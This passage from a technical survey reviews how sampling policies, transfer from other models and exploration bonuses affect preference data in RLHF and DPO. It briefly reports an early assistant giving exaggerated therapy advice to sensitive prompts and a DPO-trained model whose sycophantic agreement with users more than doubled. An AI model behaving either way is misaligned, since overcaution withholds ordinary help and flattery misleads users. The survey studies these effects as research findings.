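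Keeping one of the two policies fixed can also work in this setting. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) sample one response from the equilibrium policy for the current estimate and the other from a fixed exploration policy ρ. Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm similarly used π0 as the fixed policy. Lee and colleagues assume that the win probability is σ(φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b)), where swapping the two responses reverses the sign of φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b). They also assume that ρ covers the features, meaning that the average of φφᵀ over its responses is at least C_min in every direction.

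The regret of the main policy over T comparisons is then at most of the order of

d⁴·(log T)² / (β·C_min).

Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences grows exponentially in 1/β, while this bound depends on the diversity of ρ instead. The result also holds for many penalties other than the KL divergence. But the bound is too loose to predict how many labels are needed. C_min can't exceed 1/d, so d⁴/C_min is at least 100,000 with ten features.

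For text, a developer has to find a suitable ρ. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling at several temperatures, or from several language models, has a similar effect in practice, but they don't measure C_min for either method. A higher temperature makes a model write its rarer responses more often, while a different model can write responses that the current one would almost never produce.

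## Reusing earlier fine-tuned policies and other models

After a few rounds, a developer has saved checkpoints and can usually also use models that other organisations trained. Any of these can generate responses for the next batch of comparisons. An older checkpoint may still generate kinds of answers that the current policy no longer generates, and another organisation's model may generate good answers that the current policy has never produced.

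### Anthropic's rounds in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large project of this kind at Anthropic. Paid raters chatted with an assistant and at each turn chose between two responses, which came from either the same model or two different models. Nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters. In the helpfulness task, raters picked the more helpful response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

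| Stage | Sampling policy | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n from the starting model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The online stage lasted about five weeks, and the team replaced the policies roughly once a week. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's output less varied, so each new batch would cover a narrower range of responses. They therefore served several checkpoints at once, some from different points in a single training run and some from different rounds. This also let them compare versions of the model. They say the mix of checkpoints "perhaps" improved diversity, but they did not measure the effect.

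The later responses were better and harder to tell apart. A reward model trained on all three stages predicted the raters' choices 74% of the time on held-out base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data.

To test whether the newer data were more useful, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. One used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each stage. Human raters clearly preferred the second policy. This is one of the few tests in the field that hold the number of labels fixed and rely on human judgments throughout. But the second dataset includes best-of-16 responses as well as those of later policies. The raters also probably got better during the project, as the team acknowledges, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

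In red-teaming, raters chose the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so it moved towards more harmful material. After the first turn, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and collecting more labels in the same way would not fill this gap. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as telling mildly unhappy users to seek therapy. The team recommended that others have raters choose the better response instead.

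### New responses from old policies

Training again on comparisons from an old checkpoint requires no new labels, but their prompts and responses are fixed. Sampling new responses from the checkpoint requires new labels, but it lets the developer choose the prompts and pair the checkpoint's responses with the current policy's.

In the three-response example, suppose the developer has three policies: π0, the policy from the earlier estimate that generated C 26% of the time, and a current policy that has reached π* at β = 0.5. If each response comes from one of these three at random, about 442 of 1,000 pairs compare C with A or B, against 403 when π* generates every response. Weighted by label variance, the totals are 27 for the mixture and 28 for π*. The coverage coefficient is 1.7 for the mixture, 1 for π* and 52 for π0. Including the two older policies therefore has very little downside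 here, and it protects the developer if the current policy is worse than it looks.

The drawback of this protection grows with the number of policies. In an equal mixture of K policies, the coverage coefficient can be almost K times that of the best policy alone if the others contribute nothing useful.

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm that samples from all its past policies. The tasks have multiple steps, and a rater compares two whole sequences of actions. To generate one sequence, the algorithm picks a past round at random and runs that round's policy, starting from a situation that policies from even earlier rounds reached. A fixed baseline policy generates the other sequence. The algorithm then fits a reward function to the comparisons and trains the next policy on it, with a bonus for situations that past policies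 rarely visited.

The next policy starts training from situations that earlier policies reached, so the reward estimate has to be accurate in those situations. Sampling from the same mixture of earlier policies ensures this. A fixed baseline makes the differences within pairs easier to control, provided its own behaviour doesn't cancel out the variation the learner needs to see.

Du and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches the best one, apart from an error that depends on how well the features describe the task. The part of the gap caused by reward errors shrinks only as M^(−1/4), where M is the number of comparisons per round, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Their experiment uses a small artificial environment with 22 states and five actions, and compares the algorithm with one that sees the true rewards. No version sampled only from the latest policy, so the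 experiment doesn't show whether the mixture helps.

### A high-value policy is also a good collector

With several candidate policies available, the developer would like to sample from the one that covers π* best, but nobody can measure that directly. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, a policy's value gives some of the same information. Write gap(π) for the shortfall of π in the KL-penalised objective, and R for the range of the rewards. Their Lemma 3.1 states that

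Cov(π*|π) ≤ 1 + κ(e^(2R/β)) · gap(π)/β, where κ(x) = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x).

This function κ is unrelated to the constant κ in the earlier guarantees.

They prove the lemma with two known inequalities between divergences, but there is also a direct route. For each response, let t = π*(a)/π(a). The average of t over π's responses is 1, which gives

Cov(π*|π) − 1 = E_π[(t − 1)²] and KL(π‖π*) = E_π[t − 1 − log t].

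Cov − 1 and the KL divergence are both averages over the same responses. Dividing the first bracket by the second gives κ(t), which rises with t. If t is always at most x, then Cov − 1 is at most κ(x) times the KL divergence, which equals gap(π)/β. The limit on t comes from discarding every policy whose probabilities differ from those of π0 by more than a factor of e^(R/β). Since π* also stays within that factor, t is at most e^(2R/β).

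The limit on t is essential. Suppose a policy matches π* except that it never generates one response, which π* generates 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from π* is only about 0.01, so its value is almost perfect, but its coverage coefficient is infinite.

When R = β = 1, the guarantee is useful because κ is about 9.3, so a policy with a gap of 0.1 has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.93. When R = 3 and β = 0.5, as in the three-response example, κ is about 163,000, and the gap would have to be below about 0.000003 to guarantee a coefficient of at most 2.

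| Policy | Gap | True coefficient | Lemma 3.1 | Same bound with the true largest t | Bound from reward errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.74 | 52 | 241,000 | 113 | 206 |
| Policy that writes C 26% of the time | 0.23 | 2.1 | 75,000 | 2.9 | 6.0 |

The fifth column shows that the bound is loose mostly because it assumes the worst possible ratio. The second policy gives every response at least about a third of its target probability, and using this figure lowers the bound from 75,000 to 2.9. However, finding the true ratio requires π*.

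The last column uses another result from the same paper. If a policy is optimal for an estimated reward function that is within e of the true reward on every response (after adding a constant, which doesn't affect the policy), its coverage coefficient is at most exp(2e/β). This limit is 1.5 when β = 0.5 and errors are at most 0.1, and 55 when β = 0.1 and errors are at most 0.2. The table uses a sharper form that averages over the target's responses. A bound based on reward error is easier to interpret because a developer may have some idea of a reward model's typical error, but when β is small, even a fairly accurate reward model can produce a poor collector.

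The lemma is therefore more useful as a reason to prefer high-value samplers than as a way to calculate coverage. Close to π*, where every t is near 1, κ is close to 2 and Cov − 1 is about twice gap/β. Far from π*, the general bound gives little information about coverage.

### Why this fails without a KL penalty

Huang and colleagues give an example with one best response, worth R, and several others, each worth R − 2ε. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always produces the best response. A policy that always produces one of the others does worse by only 2ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never produces the best response.

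For example, say there are 100 responses, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0.99, and π0 picks among them evenly. A policy that always writes the same second-best response gets only 0.01 less reward than the best possible, so it is near-optimal without a KL penalty. With β = 0.5, its KL penalty is 0.5·log 100, or about 2.3, which makes it far from optimal. The optimal policy then spreads its probability almost evenly and so covers every response, and a near-optimal policy must do much the same.

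In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner usually must give up some reward to explore. With the KL penalty, sampling from a good policy provides some exploration, and a developer can reuse a policy trained on another task without first proving that the two tasks are similar.

### Self-transfer

The borrowed policies are the optimal policies for imperfect reward models, such as one trained for another language, a language model acting as judge, or a formula that measures overlap with an expert's summary. Any language model can also serve as a source, because its log-probabilities imply a reward function.

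Huang and colleagues add one more candidate, which they call the self-transfer policy. At intervals, the learner takes every comparison collected so far and trains a new policy on them offline, with a pessimistic method. This distilled policy then becomes one of the possible samplers. Its gap after T comparisons is at most of the order of

e^(2R) · (1 + κ(e^(2R/β)) · average gap/β) / √T,

where the average is over the policies that collected the data. The bracket is the coverage bound from Lemma 3.1, applied to the mixture of those policies. If they keep improving, the bracket approaches 1 and the gap falls as 1/√T, with no factor for the number of possible responses or the complexity of the policy class. The source policies have fixed flaws, but the distilled policy keeps getting better, so the learner doesn't get stuck at the level of its best source.

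The bracket takes a long time to approach 1 unless rewards are small compared with β, because the average gap must fall below about β/κ. If the gap shrinks as √(C/T), where C is the coverability of the policy class, then ignoring other constants, this takes about 87·C comparisons when R = β = 1 and about 100 billion times C when R = 3 and β = 0.5.

### Choosing among policies of unknown quality

The full algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), uses a fraction α of its comparisons for ordinary online learning. For the rest, it samples from the candidate with the highest estimated value. In every pair, the selected policy generates one response and π0 generates the other. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so TPO estimates how much each candidate improves on π0.

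The algorithm estimates each source policy's value optimistically, by adding a bonus to the fitted value. The bonus shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times the algorithm has used that policy, so a policy that has hardly been tried gets a large bonus, and a bad policy loses most of it after enough comparisons.

This doesn't work for the distilled policy, which changes whenever the learner retrains it, so a count of its past uses is not very informative. TPO instead uses a pessimistic estimate, which the policy's true value meets or exceeds with high probability. TPO therefore selects the distilled policy only once this estimate exceeds the optimistic estimates for the sources. Selecting it too late wastes some labels, but the sources and the online learner limit the loss in the meantime.

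The regret bound has two stages. Let W be the number of sources and Δ the gap of the best one. For up to about W²/Δ² comparisons, the regret from the borrowed part grows at most as W·√T, which improves on ordinary online learning if the policy class is much more complex than W. After that, the distilled policy takes over and the regret grows as √T, with no complexity factor. Ignoring constants, the change comes after about 1,600 comparisons with four sources and Δ = 0.1, and after about 160,000 with Δ = 0.01.

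The bonus in the published algorithm has large constants. It is 16·e^(2R) times the square root of the ratio between a logarithm and the number of times the source has been used. If R is 1 and the logarithm is 10, a source needs about 14 million comparisons before its bonus falls to 0.1. Regret that grows as √T is also worse than the logarithmic regret that Wu and colleagues proved for greedy sampling, though their bound still includes a factor for the complexity of the reward functions.

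### Win rate as a stand-in for coverage

Estimating values this way requires solving several hard optimisation problems, so the practical version of TPO instead estimates each candidate's win rate, which is how often its responses beat those of the current policy. This takes only a modest number of labels. Choosing the sampler then becomes a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. TPO adds a bonus to each estimated win rate, larger for candidates that have been tried less, and picks the candidate with the highest total. The current policy is also a candidate, with a win rate of one half against itself, so TPO in effect learns from a stronger candidate until the current policy overtakes it.

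Huang and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the coverage coefficient, which shows that a policy that almost never beats a near-optimal opponent must cover π* badly. But the bound is weak. Against an optimal opponent, a win rate of 1% implies a coefficient of at least 2.7, and a win rate above 25% implies nothing about the coefficient. In the three-response example, π0 wins 16% of comparisons with π*, which gives a lower bound of 1.05, although the true coefficient is 52.

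A policy can also have a high win rate but poor coverage. A policy that always writes C beats π* 62% of the time, because the win rate does not include a KL penalty. It never writes A or B, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. The paper acknowledges this problem and derives a second bound that would exclude such policies. Its algorithm still favours them, which the paper justifies by arguing that they probably cover the high-reward responses well. This is reasonable for a developer who mainly wants to find good responses, but it departs from the theory.

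### The test on a small summarisation model

The experiment trained T5-small (80 million parameters) to summarise texts from the XSum dataset. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B labelled the responses and evaluated the results. Two of the four sources were formulas, ROUGE-Lsum and BERTScore, that measure how closely a summary resembles a human-written one. The other two were the log-probabilities of larger T5 models, with 250 and 770 million parameters.

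The current policy wrote all the summaries, even when the source used to select among them was another model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 32 summaries, and the chosen source ranked them and kept the top four. The policy also wrote four more, which were used without selection. The gold reward model then scored all eight, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became the pair for DPO. Each pair therefore used eight gold scores, as in Xiong and colleagues' best-of-8 run.

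After each of three rounds, with 10,000 prompts per round, TPO's policy had these win rates over three alternatives (with 95% intervals from three runs):

| Round | Against DPO without transfer (%) | Against always using ROUGE-Lsum (%) | Against always using T5-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 1.1 | 49.5 ± 0.9 |
| 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6 | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 0.4 |
| 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 53.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |

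TPO beat ordinary on-policy training in every round. It was slightly behind the best single source in the second round and slightly ahead in the third, even though it had no advance information about which source was best. By the third round, the current policy was good enough that the algorithm had mostly gone back to sampling from it directly. With a different loss function, IPO, the final win rate over training without transfer was 55.3%, and with the loss from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* it was 52.2%.

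A win rate of 54% is a small improvement. Part of it may come from the version with transfer having 32 extra candidates per prompt to select from, a benefit that any best-of-n sampler provides. The practical algorithm doesn't train a separate distilled policy, so the experiment did not test self-transfer on its own. T5-small is about a hundred times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in many other experiments, and a larger model that already writes good summaries might gain less from crude sources such as ROUGE.

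The researchers also tried using summaries written by the larger T5 models, but this worked worse than having those models rank the current policy's summaries. They suspect the larger models' summaries were harder to learn from because the current policy would rarely have written them. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that a fully trained policy's excellent responses were poor training data for a policy at the start of training.

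### Responses from other models

Despite this problem, many public preference datasets consist largely of responses from other models. These models can supply comparisons involving responses that the current policy rarely writes. In the three-response example, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs from π0 compare C with A or B. If another model writes C half the time and π0 writes the other response in each pair, about 500 do.

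UltraFeedback is a widely used pool with four responses per prompt, from a range of language models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the similar recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The institute then used DPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on these pairs.

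This seems to require teachers better than the student. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the strong models with weak ones. For every prompt, they labelled a small model's response as chosen and the response from the next smaller model in the same family as rejected, without judging either response. All the runs below started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and the scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

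| Chosen over rejected | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of weak models worked as well as data from models more than 20 times larger. The student also improved by 2.1 points when trained on responses from a model that scored 11.4 points below it. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the best of these datasets, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on those labels gave a score of 62.9, about the same as training on the original labels.

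### How weak responses can teach a stronger model

DPO learns from the difference between two responses, which can be a useful training signal even if neither response is good. Geng and colleagues show this with an artificial goal, increasing the number of bold section headings in a response. Their model initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. After they trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, the average rose to 81.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4.

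This is the same kind of extrapolation as in Song and colleagues' example, where comparing two responses revealed that a third, outside the data, was better still. The data don't need to contain the target's responses if they contain pairs that differ in the right direction. But DPO went far past the useful point in that direction, producing 81 headings, and the labels contained no information about when to stop.

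The paper also proves a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each teacher's parameters have a part that points towards the correct answer and a part that is error. Subtracting the weaker teacher's parameters from the stronger teacher's leaves a positive amount of the correct part. When there are many parameters, the teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm if training stops in time. The assumption that errors are nearly unrelated is more plausible for randomly chosen teachers than for language models trained on much the same text, which may share mistakes.

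Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that helps to explain both the gains and the risks. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently from π_l, then DPO's ideal solution is

π(a) ∝ π0(a) · (π_w(a)/π_l(a))^(1/β).

When the larger model's response is always the chosen one, these distributions are the two models. DPO then favours whatever the larger model writes more often than the smaller one, including its habits of style. Because of the exponent, with β = 0.1, a response that the larger model is twice as likely as the smaller one to write gets 1,024 times its original weight, relative to a response that both models write equally often. A real network only approximates this solution, but the labels give no way to tell better answers from quirks.

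### Side effects of pairing two fixed models

Olmo 3, a later open model, uses this method on a large scale. Its DPO data contain 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports these figures. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with users for its own sake, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the judged pairs.

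Longer responses are another likely side effect. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the chosen response is at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Qwen pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, so using a judge doesn't remove the problem.

The Olmo 3 team found that the contrast between the two responses in each pair was critical. They first tried updating the previous generation's dataset with responses from better models, but saw no improvement. The judged pairs became useful once the team designed them to have a large quality gap. The Qwen pairs and the judged pairs improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

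The method doesn't help every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested several datasets on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which averages 40.2% over seven benchmarks. A mixed preference dataset made for a small Olmo 2 model raised the average by 3.18 points. Pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised it by only 0.17 points, and pairs from the 32B and 1B Olmo 2 models raised it by 1.32. Much of the mixed dataset's advantage was in instruction following, where it added 9.2 points. A large size difference between the two models generating the pairs is therefore not enough, and a mixed pool may be safer than a single pair of models.

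### Quality or contrast

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The student improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, and wider gaps brought no further benefit. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the student's own, but made little difference after that.

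Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both responses were much better than anything the student would write, and training lowered the probability of both. The researchers suspect the student was learning to avoid good behaviour.

Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about quality, using the same 8-billion-parameter student. They ranked responses to UltraFeedback prompts with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected response from the second-best tier to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response raised it from 25.8% to 36.5%.

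Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so they tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 points from widening the gap with the same chosen responses.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If most of the UltraFeedback pairs already had enough contrast, widening the gap further should do little, as Geng and colleagues also found. Their student gained less when the chosen responses were well below its own level, which would explain some of the loss from low-quality responses. They also averaged over 11 benchmarks. The other paper's largest effects were on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, and its differences on the mathematics test GSM8K were only a point or two.

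But Pan and colleagues go too far in suggesting that we shouldn't expect a model to do much better than the chosen responses. They also prove that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, but the proof assumes that nothing learned about one response applies to another. The experiment with headings is a clear counterexample for a real network.

### When other models' data match on-policy data

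None of these results shows that responses from other models can replace on-policy sampling, because the main experiments compare one off-policy dataset with another. Two smaller tests by Geng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same eight benchmarks. In one, both responses in each pair came from weaker models in UltraFeedback, and the average score rose from 63.9 to 64.5. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the rejected ones, and the average rose to 64.3. The gains were similar, but so small that the tests could hardly have detected a difference between the two sources. The datasets also used different prompts.

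Pan and colleagues tested a mixture by replacing some of the rejected responses with ones that the student itself had written:

| Quality of the chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low | 0 | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
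| Low | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Adding a small share of on-policy text raised AlpacaEval scores by almost five points when the chosen responses were good and by about two when they were poor. Doubling the share gave no further gain. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the high-quality mixture lost about two points. So, at least for general chat, the student's own responses supplied something that a good pool from other models lacked. Larger shares were not tried because earlier work had found that relying heavily on such data can make training unstable.

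Using the current policy for every rejected response also has a drawback. If the chosen responses are fixed, then for small β the DPO gradient is almost the same as that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. The rejected responses drop out because the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval and plain fine-tuning reached 35.8%. The policy mostly imitates the model that wrote the chosen responses, so the quality of those responses matters a great deal.

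Other models' responses are most useful early on, when the student still writes few good answers. A fixed pool of responses doesn't improve with the student, and the student may overtake a teacher that was once better. The practical version of TPO therefore keeps measuring the win rate. A developer using another model's responses could apply the same rule by having raters compare a few of them with the current student's responses in each round, and dropping the other model once it wins less than half of these comparisons.

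## Adding an exploration bonus to the sampling policy

Another model can only supply answers that it already writes fairly often. To find other answers, a developer can train the current policy to favour responses that might still be excellent, given the comparisons so far. Theorists call this optimism, and Xie and colleagues' result on coverability also relies on it. Xiong and colleagues' enhancer explores in a similar way, but it needs a formula for uncertainty that nobody has for neural networks. XPO, VPO and SELM, three algorithms published in May 2024, avoid this problem by adding one term, the exploration bonus, to the DPO loss.

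### How on-policy sampling can stall

*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, which introduces XPO, motivates the bonus with a problem with two possible responses. The better response has reward 1 and the other ½, but π0 writes the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)), about 4 in a million at β = 0.01. The learner chooses between π0 and a target policy that nearly always writes the better response.

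Online DPO starts from π0, so nearly every pair compares the worse response with itself. Both policies fit such a pair equally well, so it doesn't move the learner away from π0. With a probability of at least roughly 37%, the learner is still at π0 after ½·exp(1/(8β)) pairs, or about 134,000 pairs at β = 0.01, with a shortfall of at least 1/8. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for greedy sampling is consistent with this because it contains a factor of exp(1/β).

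The proof assumes that the learner breaks every tie in favour of π0, but an optimistic learner breaks ties the other way. The delay also depends heavily on β. The proof requires β to be below about 0.087, and just under that value it guarantees a delay of only two pairs.

### The XPO algorithm

In each round of XPO, the current policy writes one response and π0 writes the other, ã. A rater labels the pair, which joins all the earlier ones. The next policy is the one that minimises

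α·Σ log π(ã) − Σ log σ( β·log[π(a⁺)/π0(a⁺)] − β·log[π(a⁻)/π0(a⁻)] ).

The first sum is the bonus, which lowers the probability of the responses π0 wrote, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. In the two-response problem, a single pair is enough to make the learner switch to the target when the bonus is included, because the target gives the worse response a far lower probability than π0 does.

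The bonus also helps in the three-response example when the first 100 pairs never compare C with another response. Without it, C's probability could fall to 0.6%. Suppose implied rewards are limited to between 0 and 3 and the estimates for A and B are accurate. The DPO loss doesn't limit C's reward in this case, so even a small bonus raises it to 3, and the next policy generates C 72% of the time. About 71 of the next 100 pairs then compare C with A or B. Had C been no better than A, it would have won only half of its comparisons with A, and its estimated reward would have fallen.

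The bonus works as optimism because of the formula behind DPO. The best value that any policy can reach under a reward function r is β·log Z, and r(a) = β·log(π(a)/π0(a)) + β·log Z for every response. Averaging over π0's responses gives

β·log Z = E_π0[r] − β·E_π0[log(π/π0)].

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, so we can set E_π0[r] to zero. The best attainable value is then β·KL(π0‖π). Making π0's responses less likely therefore means choosing a reward function with the largest attainable improvement over π0 from among those that fit the labels about equally well.

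The algorithm never calculates how uncertain a reward is. Raising C's reward doesn't increase the DPO loss while no label involves C, but it does once many labels show C losing. However, π0 also rarely writes gibberish, so the bonus alone doesn't separate good answers that π0 rarely writes from nonsense. The policy class must generalise from the labels to separate them.

### What the theorem guarantees

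Suppose that the policy class contains π* and N policies in all, and that |log(π/π0)| never exceeds V/β. After T pairs, the best policy so far has a shortfall of at most the order of

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·log N / T),

apart from logarithmic factors. R is the range of the rewards, and C is the coverability of the class, meaning how well the best single distribution could cover all its policies. C is at most 2 in the two-response problem, however rarely π0 writes the better response, so the delay of exp(1/(8β)) disappears.

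The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. The first is how much the learner underestimates the best attainable value, which the bonus controls. The second is the error in the estimated reward gap between the current policy's response and π0's. The DPO loss keeps this error small on past pairs, and low coverability limits how often a new policy can produce responses where the error is large.

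This last step is why π0 generates the second response. If the same policy generates it in every round, only the first response can be unfamiliar. Any other fixed policy would also work, and so would a random choice among all the policies so far. According to the paper, if the current policy generates both responses, the algorithm can stop exploring when β is small.

Optimisation remains a weak point because the bonus makes the loss non-convex, even for the linear softmax class. The loss probably becomes harder to optimise as β falls.

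### VPO and SELM

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives VPO from the same formula. VPO sets the average reward to zero under a fixed calibration policy, which can differ from π0, and the bonus lowers the probability of that policy's responses. The current policy generates both responses in each comparison. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

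VPO's regret bound grows as √T, but with a factor of exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the reward weights. At B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. XPO's bound avoids this dependence on 1/β. In simulations with ten responses and β = 1, averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable α had lower total regret in the long run than the same learner without a bonus, but slightly higher regret over the first 100 rounds.

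SELM (self-exploring language models) ends up with the same bonus as XPO. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, trace this bonus to an objective that subtracts the average reward of π0's responses. Unlike XPO, SELM was introduced without a guarantee on how many labels it needs.

### When the bonus cancels out

Subtracting a baseline is essential. Without one to fix the level of the rewards, the most direct optimistic method favours reward functions with a high best attainable value, β·log Z. Li and colleagues prove that this bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty. Adding 10 to every reward raises the value by 10 but changes neither the fit to the labels nor the resulting policy. Substituting r = β·log(π/π0) makes Z the sum of all the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so β·log Z is zero.

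With some other penalties, the uncorrected bonus does harm. For the family that they study, its push on each response is proportional to

(π0/π)^(1−s),

where s is 0 for the forward KL divergence, ½ for the Hellinger distance and 1 for the usual KL penalty. When s is below 1, the push is strongest on the responses that π0 already favours, and the bonus is largest when the policy equals π0. The abstract describes this bias as a failure under KL regularisation too, but for the usual KL penalty the proof shows only that the bonus does nothing.

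This criticism mostly does not apply to the three algorithms as people run them. Cen and colleagues had already noticed the ambiguity and introduced the calibration policy to remove it, and Li and colleagues accept that the implemented bonuses can work. Their objection to VPO is stronger. In practice, VPO uses rejected responses instead of samples from the calibration policy. The distribution of those responses changes as the policy improves, but the theorem assumes a fixed distribution.

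Their fix, the General Exploratory Bonus, must most strongly encourage responses that earlier policies rarely generated, with π0 standing in for those policies. Under the usual KL penalty, the bonus is the average of u(π(a)) over responses a sampled from π0, where u can be any suitable decreasing function. Setting u(π) = −log π gives XPO's bonus, and the new versions use functions such as −π and 1/π. The framework also extends to the other penalties, for which the earlier derivations fail.

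### Comparisons that miss the uncertainty

An exploration bonus can favour the right responses but still pair them with the wrong ones for comparison. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this happens in VPO. VPO's bonus favours responses whose rewards are uncertain relative to those of the calibration policy's responses. But the current policy generates both responses in each pair, so the labels compare the uncertain responses with each other instead of with the calibration policy's responses.

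Suppose π0 generates three responses with equal probability. The first has reward 1, the other two have reward 0, and the calibration policy generates the first more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include the first response, so the comparison doesn't constrain that response's estimated reward. The learner then maximizes the estimated improvement over the calibration policy by giving the first response the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest. The next policy generates the first response with probability at most exp(−R/β), where R is the highest reward the learner can assign. The next pair almost certainly doesn't include it either, so the learner gives it the lowest reward again.

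When R/β is at least 3, Li and Yan prove that this trap has at least a 16% chance of lasting for ½·exp(R/β) rounds, with a shortfall of at least ½ in each. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, during which regret grows linearly. The trap comes from the bonus rather than from poor coverage, since π0 generates the best response a third of the time. The example relies on a calibration policy that mostly generates the best response, and the proof wouldn't apply if π0 were the calibration policy.

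Generating the second response with the calibration policy, as XPO does with π0, is a natural remedy, but Li and Yan's second example shows that it can fail. In the example, π0 almost always generates a response with reward 0. It generates each of the other two responses, which have rewards R and R − 2, with probability 1/k. Both beat π0's usual response almost every time, so the labels don't show which is better. The optimistic learner assigns both the highest reward and generates them equally often, so its regret is 0.93 per round at β = 0.1.

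With probability at least 1/64, the learner still falls short (by at least 0.01, in the proof's weaker bound) until the number of rounds reaches k or ½·e^R, whichever is smaller. At R = 10 and with k large enough, this is again about 11,000 rounds. A few direct comparisons of the two good responses would show which is better, because the better one wins 88% of them.

Li and Yan therefore change the baseline each round. The previous policy writes one response and the current policy writes the other. The current policy then serves as the calibration policy for the next update. The bonus favors the policy that could improve most on the current one, and the next pair tests that improvement by comparing the two. In the second example, once both policies write the two good responses, about half the pairs compare those responses directly.

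The regret of this method is at most of the order of

τ + k^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

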